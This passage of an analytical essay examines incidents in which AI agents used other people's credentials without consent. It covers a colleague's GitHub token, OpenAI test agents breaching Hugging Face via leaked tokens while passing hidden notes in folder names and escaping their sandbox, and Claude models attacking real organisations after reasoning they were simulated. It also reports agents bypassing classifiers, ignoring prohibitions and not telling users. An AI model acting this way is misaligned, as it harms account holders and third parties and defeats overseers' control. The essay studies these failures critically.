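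The diagnosis also fits the GitHub case, since nothing in the employee's request ruled out using a colleague's token. It fits less well when a model broke an explicit prohibition. During its trial, Opus 4.6 misused an internal tool by switching on a setting whose name warned people that they would be fired for using it for something else. A nearly finished version of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, was instructed not to fetch web pages in a certain way. In its written reasoning, it called the instructions "unambiguous", but then settled on a narrower reading and fetched the page that way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model did not tell the user.

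Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found activity associated with rule violation and security risk, even when the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show either. This suggests that the model had noticed that something might be forbidden. Longer lists of prohibitions would therefore only partly help, at least with Claude, and eagerness seems to explain more of these cases than permissive reading does.

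Training can encourage that eagerness. In September 2026 Anthropic released one new model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that some of the exercises that trained the model to operate a computer had inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in exercises outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future training. The finding suggests that a model rewarded for getting past a login may try to do the same in other settings. It doesn't explain the GitHub case, which involved an earlier model and a token that someone had left behind, not a guessed password.

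OpenAI's monitoring system grades misaligned actions by severity, from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI gives several examples:

- deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval
- disabling monitoring systems
- disguising actions to get round security controls
- uploading potentially sensitive data, including credentials, to services that nobody has approved

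Level 4 applies only when an action is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen the monitor assign it only in artificial tests.

When an agent borrows a credential, however, the relevant reaction is the owner's rather than the user's. Ana might be surprised that her agent had used Ben's token and still be glad that her change went in. Ben is the one likely to object, but the definition of level 3 doesn't mention the token's owner. A monitor that applied it literally could rate the use of a colleague's token as less serious than the loss of the user's own files.

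### How often it happens

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by giving both models the opening stretches of coding sessions from its own internal use and having them continue from the same point. Another model simulated the tool responses, and the monitor graded the results. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

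The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning-effort settings. It also noticed stronger effects when the instructions stress persistence.

Other figures come from the companies' monitoring of their own internal use:

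| Model and date of card | What the developer looked for | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Concerning actions, among them aggressive acquisition of tokens, in a sample of about 10% of actions | "Occasional" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attempts to get round restrictions, including searches for missing credentials | Under 0.01% of completions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Severity level 3 actions of every kind | "Low", but more often than GPT-5.5 |
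| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access to a service | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Working round safety classifiers or permission checks | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

No row isolates the use of another person's credential. The percentages are also per completion, so a user may encounter attempts more often than they suggest. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them. At exactly 0.01%, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including an attempt if attempts were spread evenly. But Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions mostly when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or a bug was in its way. The figures don't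 show how often an agent that runs into a missing login uses somebody's credential without permission, which an account holder would want to know.

Three results of "under 0.01%" can't show a trend either, but other comparisons help a little. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 got around restrictions about as often as the earlier Claude Mythos 5. During one evaluation, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to guess passwords to get back in. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. It was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, but it ignored explicit constraints less than previously released models. These results show some improvement on Mythos 5 but not a steady decline in such behavior, and OpenAI's Sol did worse than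 GPT-5.5.

Good test results are also weaker evidence here than they appear. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 computer tasks that were impossible to complete properly and planted an obviously improper workaround, such as taking credentials to get past a login. The model took these opportunities slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, yet it used a colleague's GitHub token in daily work. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing it into its internal coding tools, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later internal use. Anthropic says this is partly because the worst actions are rare and its automated tests have difficulty imitating very long sessions.

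### The gym experiment

In August 2026, the security firm Aikido reported that Opus 4.6 had broken a gym's booking rules in nine of ten test runs. The experiment used an invented gym and members to recreate a real incident, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026). Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, had asked his agent to book a gym class, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym's website allowed. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. Without being told to, it cancelled the reservation of the member at the top, which moved Bird up to third.

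In Aikido's version, the gym meant to limit bookings to one week ahead, but its system did not properly enforce the limit. The agent exceeded it in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message. In two runs it also cancelled another member's reservation, which was possible because the system did not check that the person cancelling owned the booking.

The agent did all this with its own user's access and nobody else's password or token, so the nine-out-of-ten figure does not measure how often Opus 4.6 borrows credentials. The booking system correctly identified the user, who had asked for a place in a class and agreed to let the agent make bookings. The failure was in authorisation, because the system had authority over every reservation and used it for someone entitled to change only one. In this it resembles Hardy's compiler. The other member lost a place without agreeing to it,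 but an identity check would not have prevented that.

The experiment is more informative about permissive reading. In most runs, the agent acted as though a limit that the software didn't enforce was no limit. It took the action that left another member worse off much less often. Even the finding about permissive reading may not hold for other agents, because Aikido tested one version of one agent framework, OpenClaw, on one invented application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Its researchers thought more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals.

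### Does leaving a token on the machine amount to agreeing?

One could argue that the agents in these cases had implied consent, because a user who leaves a token on a machine, lets an agent work there freely and insists on results has agreed to the token's use. The strength of this argument depends on whose token it is.

If the credential is the user's own, the defence has some force, because the user is entitled to permit its use broadly, without approving each step. Someone who knows that a Slack token is on the computer, and knowingly gives an agent full access to that computer, has arguably authorised the agent to look things up with the token. The argument weakens as the agent's use of a credential departs from the user's own. Asking a help bot a question is close to what the user would have done anyway. Copying a cloud credential to another machine is further away, and spending money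 with it would be further still.

A user's demand for results adds very little to the case that they consented. A manager who insists on having a contract out by midnight has not agreed to let an assistant forge her signature. The fact that the user could have foreseen the behaviour doesn't establish consent either. According to OpenAI, telling a model to persist makes such behaviour more pronounced, so a user who writes that instruction may deserve some of the blame for what follows without having agreed to it.

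A user's permission, however broad, doesn't justify using a colleague's token. The employee who wanted a pull request could consent to the use of their own name, but not the colleague's, and Opus 4.6 was aware that the token was somebody else's. The colleague may have been careless, which is a reason to revoke the token and perhaps to talk to the colleague about storing the next one properly, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to use it.

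If an agent can't tell whose token it has found, it should assume the token isn't the user's. If that assumption is wrong, the user has to answer an unnecessary question, whereas the opposite mistake leads the agent to act under someone else's name without their knowledge.

### What asking would cost

Agents that ask about everything are tiresome, and developers try to prevent this behavior. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a way of avoiding the task, and one of its test environments checks whether agents ask permission when the task is clear and no policy requires them to ask.

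Developers cite the low published rates of attempts to get round restrictions as reassurance, but those rates are also a reason for an agent to ask before using a credential it finds, because the questions would probably be infrequent. If a model tries to get round a restriction in fewer than one completion in 10,000, replacing each attempt with a question would add fewer than one question per 10,000 completions. The real number would be higher, because an agent cautious enough to ask about a colleague's token would also ask about some tokens it was free to use. Even ten times as many questions would come to fewer than one per 1,000 completions.

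Delay is a more serious problem than the number of questions. In the GitHub case, the employee had just given the model a task, and logging in should have taken them about a minute. But a pipeline that stops at two in the morning may stand idle until somebody wakes up. Users can largely prevent this for their own credentials by giving a standing permission before they go to bed that specifies which login the agent may use, on which machines and for what. The user can't authorize the use of a colleague's token, so the agent has to ask the colleague, perhaps through a prompt on their phone, or report that it lacks access and leave the user to arrange it. If the colleague is away, the work has to wait, as it would for a human employee without the right access.

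Telling an agent to check first works in some settings. Anthropic found that it made Opus 4.6 noticeably safer in coding tasks. But when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, it kept using unapproved workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them.

Software can also do some of the checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. Anthropic thinks this substantially reduces the risk of reckless actions but does not expect it to eliminate them. In rare cases, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting past safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A classifier that judges whether the user agreed needs the user's own words, because the agent's account of them may be wrong.

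## Leaked credentials of strangers: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The GitHub token in Anthropic's trial belonged to a colleague of the employee who had set the task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used the tokens of people outside the company. These people had accounts on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and their tokens were publicly visible on the internet. The agents used the tokens, along with flaws in several pieces of software, to break into Hugging Face's servers.

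Three accounts cover most of what is public. OpenAI published a technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as the company saw it before learning whose agents were responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

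OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' findings. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts are best taken as estimates.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model to learn what its safeguards have to prevent. It turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because otherwise the results would reflect the filters rather than the model's ability.

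The test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a target machine by retrieving a hidden piece of information. Each agent had permission to attack one target through one specified flaw, and its instructions made clear that other approaches would fail. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them.

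About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for a way to cheat, and these agents rarely gave up.

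Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing solutions, the motive OpenAI (2026) first announced. The agents had worked out how to generate the hidden information without attacking their targets, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

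### Signs in May and June

Agents had used strangers' tokens up to eight weeks before the July break-in. On May 13 an agent in a training run with limited web access could not find a file it needed, so it searched for it on Hugging Face with a user's exposed token. On May 26 other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a small program under a user's account to relay its web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, but in both cases agents used people's credentials without their consent.

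The agents had also begun to communicate. On May 12 one left a note in the package store asking for a missing file, and others found it and added notes of their own. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time that the agents were using other people's tokens.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents generated so much traffic that the store went down on July 4. Responders discovered only then that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credential from new work and let the tests resume on July 7.

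OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Its response to the June 27 alert is the hardest to excuse, because the monitoring had worked and people had looked at the result.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents were back on the internet on July 8. They could no longer leave messages in files, so they wrote them in folder names. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives described this workaround at a security conference in August. In the five days after July 8, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

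Agents exploited flaws in the package store to reach the outside world. The store had permission to contact other servers and the agents did not, so it became what Hardy called a confused deputy when it made requests for them. On July 9, an agent also took control of the machine running its sandbox.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in one public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could add material to the site and posted the credentials for other agents to use. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials, and neither source explains the difference.

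The tokens gave the agents an identity they had been unable to get themselves. Some had tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had seen none succeed. Agents also requested access to datasets whose owners approve each user. One agent chose a token for such a request because the account behind it looked more established and so more likely to be approved. A few agents got access to datasets through requests like these. If they had no accounts of their own, the approvals presumably went to account holders who had never asked for them.

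The main intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Agents used their access to Hugging Face, together with flaws in its systems, to extract the company's own credentials, and these opened further systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker, a server process that handles users' datasets, to administrator access across several groups of machines. By the end they had:

- run code on 41 production workers
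- downloaded four private code repositories
- copied private data, including a large file from a user's account
- obtained credentials for the company's internal network and messaging platform

One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which was closed without being merged. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site.

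About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". At least one declined to participate for ethical reasons, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. One considered reporting exposed credentials, then reasoned that this wasn't its task.

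The agents also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not name the services. Hugging Face had mentioned Modal, which rents out computing power, but later clarified that the agents had broken into an application run by a Modal customer, not into Modal itself.

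### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. It cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. By then it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, called in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents. Its analysts had first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them from processing the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

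OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to find out whether its own data was safe.

The tests were still running on July 19, when agents went much further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 secrets from the service that stores the company's credentials. A monitoring alert finally led staff to stop ExploitGym. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. In OpenAI's more cautious account, two of the credentials matched and other evidence supported the connection. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly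 on July 21.

### Whose credentials the agents used

The agents used at least four kinds of credential, and the owners' consent differed in each case.

| Credential | Whose identity it carried | What it opened | What the owner had agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login for the package store | OpenAI's research programs | The store | Fetching software packages |
| Administrator rights over the store | An administrator | Control of the store | Nothing |
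| Exposed user tokens | Individual account holders | Their accounts on Hugging Face and elsewhere | No known agreement to the agents' use |
| Secrets from Hugging Face's systems | Mostly the company's servers and services | Servers, private code, internal messages | Use by Hugging Face itself |

The shared login resembles the token Ben left for a nightly job, which permitted more than he had in mind. OpenAI issued the login so that agents could fetch packages, but it also let them write to the store. The agents used that write access to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI was both the account holder and the system owner, so the misuse of this login wronged nobody else. The company could have prevented it by giving the login narrower permissions.

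Nobody had granted the administrator rights, so there was no agreement to interpret too broadly or misread. A flaw made the software behave as if somebody had granted them.

Each account holder had presumably created their token in the ordinary way, and Hugging Face correctly treated requests carrying an exposed token as coming from that token's account. The account holders had not agreed to this use, but the site had no way to check whether they had. A narrower scope or a shorter lifetime might have limited what the agents could do with the tokens.

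The most damaging secrets were those taken from Hugging Face. Most of them identified machines, but at least one was a user's token for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face had the right to decide who could use any of them, and it had kept them on private systems, so the agents could not have thought they had permission.

OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to attack a test machine. Even if they had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, they had no right to permit one.

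### Is an exposed credential free to use?

Someone might still defend the use of the 14 tokens, or at least think it much less serious than theft, because the agents did not have to break into anything to get them. The argument would go like this:

1. The token was in a public place, where anyone could read it.
2. Reading what is public wrongs nobody.
3. The service accepts the token from anyone who presents it.
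4. Therefore anyone may present it.

The first premise is true of these tokens. The second is mostly right, though a person who finds a stranger's leaked medical file may have good reason to stop reading. The third is true of any bearer token. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises describe what people can read and what a service will accept, and the conclusion is about what people are permitted to do.

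The argument also needs the premise that account holders permit whatever the service accepts. This confuses availability with permission. If acceptance amounted to permission, anyone who stole a token would also have the right to use it.

Using a token also goes further than reading it, because presenting a token makes a request in somebody else's name. Similarly, anyone who receives a firm's letter may look at the letterhead, but they may not use it to write to the firm's bank. The agents were already acting in other people's names before they uploaded anything, because testing whether a token works requires using it.

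There is no sign that any of the owners decided to give up their tokens, as someone might leave an old chair on the pavement for anyone to take. All 14 credentials were in the same dataset, so it's quite possible that one person published them by mistake and the others had no part in it. Even an account holder who no longer cares about a token has not given up the account, and whatever the next user does will still appear under the account holder's name.

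Carelessness is a more plausible charge, at least against whoever published the dataset. It could affect how much sympathy the account holders deserve, and perhaps who should pay for the damage. But being careless with a credential doesn't mean consenting to its use, and the same was true of the Anthropic employee who misplaced a GitHub token.

The agents may well have done little harm to some of the account owners. The tokens were already public, so anyone could have used them, and on two of the four other services the agents only read data. But the person whose storage account held the agents' files fared worse. By July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their findings, the account had already turned up in Hugging Face's investigation of an attack that it had reported to law enforcement. Until the two companies made the connection, anyone who looked into the account could have suspected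 its owner. The dataset owners who approved requests from the agents were also misled about who was asking.

The argument does succeed in some cases. Companies publish login details for demonstration accounts, and a library may write its guest network password on the wall. Nobody needs to ask before using these credentials, because the person entitled to give permission has published them for others to use. That purpose is usually clear from the context, as when a page says "log in with this account to try the software." Personal tokens scattered through a dataset are not offered in this way, and an agent that can't tell whether a credential was meant for others to use has no grounds for assuming that it was.

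Modal's customer is a harder case. The application required no login, so anyone could send it requests, and ordinary use may have been acceptable. But the agents took control of the machine it ran on, and leaving an application open to requests hardly gives people permission to do that.

The agents themselves don't seem to have relied on the argument. Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. When agents looked for permission, they usually asked each other. One discovered that Modal's customer had left email credentials on the hijacked machine, and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It posted the idea on the message board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied.

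The veto was reasonable, since the email would have gone out through an account that the agents had no right to use. But the agent that objected had itself found and shared the Hugging Face users' credentials. It recognised that contacting a person under false pretences was wrong, but apparently did not think that using people's accounts without contacting them was wrong enough to stop. The agents also could not authorise use of the accounts by agreeing among themselves, however orderly the procedure, because none of them had any authority over the accounts.

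### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from its research environment and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. One of its two groups of longer-term measures restricts what agents can reach. Risky tests now run in stronger sandboxes, with several independent barriers between them and the internet. If such barriers had held in July, the agents could not have used the strangers' tokens, whether or not they were willing to.

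The other measures are meant to catch or prevent bad behaviour. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and wants alerts to reach staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is easier to achieve for an incident that has already been studied. In June, an alert did reach people, and they let the test continue. The new expectation that staff will pause the work may therefore matter more than the monitor.

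OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, models broke into systems outside the test at less than 1% of the previous rate. This is encouraging but slightly puzzling, because many of the agents in July already knew they were out of bounds. Perhaps knowing the limits has little effect on these models unless someone also tells them to respect those limits.

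None of this makes a leaked token safe, and an account holder can revoke one only after learning of the leak.

### What the account holders knew

Nothing indicates that the 14 account holders knew on July 10 that their tokens were exposed or that agents were using them. Anyone who knew would probably have revoked their token. The users whose tokens agents started using in May presumably did not know either.

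The first public warning came on July 16, when Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and check their accounts for recent activity. It also promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". An attentive user could have discovered the misuse from that day on. For the tokens exposed in May, the warning came about two months after the exposure, and it gave no user a particular reason to think their own token was involved.

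On July 28 OpenAI disclosed the use of accounts on other services and said that it would continue to notify the services' owners. A service could then tell the account holders, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any did. Its later technical report describes the 14 credentials in some detail but doesn't mention whether anyone told the people they belonged to. Hugging Face may have told them privately.

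The people whose credentials were used need this information most. They may have to explain a repository they didn't create or a dataset they didn't ask to see, and they can't do that if a service replaces their token without telling them. OpenAI's new procedure for such incidents includes deciding who coordinates "affected-party notifications where appropriate". The procedure would be modestly better if it stated that a person whose credential an agent has used always counts as an affected party.

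Organisations with no connection to a developer are in a similar position. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, warned about test agents reaching Indian organisations. An organisation that finds such an agent in its systems has not agreed to any test and may have only its own records to work from. Even Hugging Face, which had help from outside specialists and evidence that included a trace of OpenAI's systems, did not know on July 16 whose agents had attacked it.

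## Acting on a mistaken belief that access was permitted

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, in four incidents that the company disclosed in July and September 2026, but they mostly stated that the systems were part of the exercise. This was false, and the organisations had not agreed to any of this. How far the mistake excuses the models depends on how they came to make it, which Anthropic judges quite differently in its two reports.

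### The four incidents

OpenAI's July 21 announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts the review had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

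The incidents comprise seven runs by four models, including four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. All were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't specify a test scope, which is the set of systems and actions that a security test permits.

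| Model | What it said about its target | Whose credentials or data it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | A third party's password and further credentials, and one person's personal information | It hit the limit on how much text it could process |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | A company's credentials and its users' data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
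| Internal research model | Simulated | One organisation's files, with the help of tokens and passwords | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A security company's credentials, which opened its live database | The session timed out |

Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After more than 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, read chat histories and deleted an account. Those users had presumably agreed to let the company store their messages, but not to let a test model search them.

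Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package ran on 15 outside machines before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Mythos 5 then used one company's credentials to enter its database. The company had chosen to run unfamiliar software, but that did not give the software's author permission to enter its systems.

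The research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It concluded that the internet it could reach was a sealed replica and that neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. It tried to get into several of them and got into one. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It realised that the task was impossible and tried to end the session, but a second misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to end the session seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

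None of the organisations had asked for any of this, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed it.

### Sincere, reasonable and convenient mistakes

Suppose Ana's agent uses Ben's token because it thinks the repository is a training copy and Ben is an invented employee. The belief is sincere if the agent holds it and isn't merely writing it down. It is reasonable if the available evidence supports it, for example because Ana said so and nothing has contradicted her. It is motivated if the agent holds it because it lets the task continue, and would have judged equally good evidence differently if it had supported a less convenient conclusion. A belief can be both sincere and motivated, since people who talk themselves into something often do end up believing it. An agent's sincerity is therefore a weak defense of its decision to use the token.

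The content of the agent's mistaken belief also matters. Mythos 5 and the research model claimed that Ben was simulated, which would mean there was nobody whose consent they needed. Opus 4.7 claimed that he was real but "in scope", which would mean somebody must have obtained his consent. Proof that a target is real refutes the claim of simulation but doesn't show whether the target agreed to take part.

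Even a reasonable mistake doesn't change what the account holder agreed to. The passenger in Simons's vaccination example created the false appearance of consent herself by holding out her arm. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents had done nothing to suggest that they welcomed an attack; the misleading appearance came from the prompt and the misconfigured environment. If the models' mistake was reasonable, the organisations still have a complaint, mainly against the people who ran the test. Anthropic more or less accepts this and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

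### The case for an operational failure

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its actions. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

This argument has considerable merit, because the prompt wrongly said that the models had no internet access. A model that then reaches something resembling the internet has to conclude either that the prompt is wrong or that someone has built a copy. Security test designers do build realistic copies, so a convincing website doesn't prove that the model has reached the real internet. A capture-the-flag exercise also requires attacking systems, and this one set no limits on where to look. Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept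 the models off the internet.

Some later experiments support the same conclusion. Anthropic re-ran the research model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every run, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task, but the software prevented it.

But the July account relied heavily on the models' own explanations, and one of those was already hard to accept. Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was staged, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

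### Reading the same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the issue in the other 27%.

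The gap is very large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the copies hadn't read the prompt. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret ambiguous evidence differently from one without such a reason.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the prompt could justify assuming a simulation. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% confident that it is in a simulation, so the odds that the internet is real are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each observation is four times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. After one observation the odds are 4 to 99, and the model is right to keep assuming a simulation. After five independent observations the odds are 1,024 to 99 (4⁵ to 99), a 91% probability that the internet is real. Actual observations aren't independent, because one very good replica would account for many of them at once, so the odds should still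 rise, but more slowly than this.

By contrast, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. The model acknowledged it in about 88% of answers soon after committing to publish the package, around 15% by action 250, and close to zero by the time it published the package at about action 1,400. Part of this change may be an artefact of memory, because the software periodically condensed the model's earlier work into a summary, and the figure jumped to about 40% after one of these summaries.

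The research model did better. It used around 50,000 words and word fragments of reasoning to test whether the internet was real, and some of what it found was ambiguous. Even so, it counted only 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item by itself counted 66%. When Anthropic replayed this reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

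Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a similar bias in Mythos 5. They studied a separate incident in which the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had attacked the maintainer of a real software project and claimed that this person was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all of which favoured a simulation. For instance, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete the task. However,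 bad arguments that the maintainer was real may have been harder to spot, since that conclusion was correct.

### Changing the evidence

If a mistaken belief explains what an agent did, correcting the belief should change what it does. Anthropic tested this by resampling. It took a transcript up to a chosen point, edited the evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated any tool responses the model needed, so nobody else could be harmed.

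For Mythos 5, the crucial point was action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package. It said that its target might be real in about 11% of re-runs without edits, and in 88% of re-runs with added signs of a real system. Yet it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs in both cases. In one re-run, it described the registry as either real or a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

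Evidence that the model would have acted the same way had it known the system was real weakens its excuse more than any of its bad inferences do, because "I thought it was a simulation" only excuses someone who would otherwise have behaved differently.

When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went on to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model responded to knowing that a target was real, but not much to the likelihood that it was. An agent that has to be certain a system is real before it will leave it alone will attack many real systems, because it will rarely be certain.

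Opus 4.7 was different. It usually accepted that the company was real, so further proof of this changed little. Signs that it lacked permission had a large effect:

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to get past a login, or scanned the system | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
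| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The operational account fits Opus 4.7 better than Mythos 5, since the missing information was about permission and supplying it mostly worked. But Opus 4.7 could have noticed the gap without help. The model mentioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked, without giving it new evidence, who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, and it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

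On average, Opus 4.7 gave a 25% probability that its target was a real company with no connection to the exercise. That risk was too high to justify going ahead.

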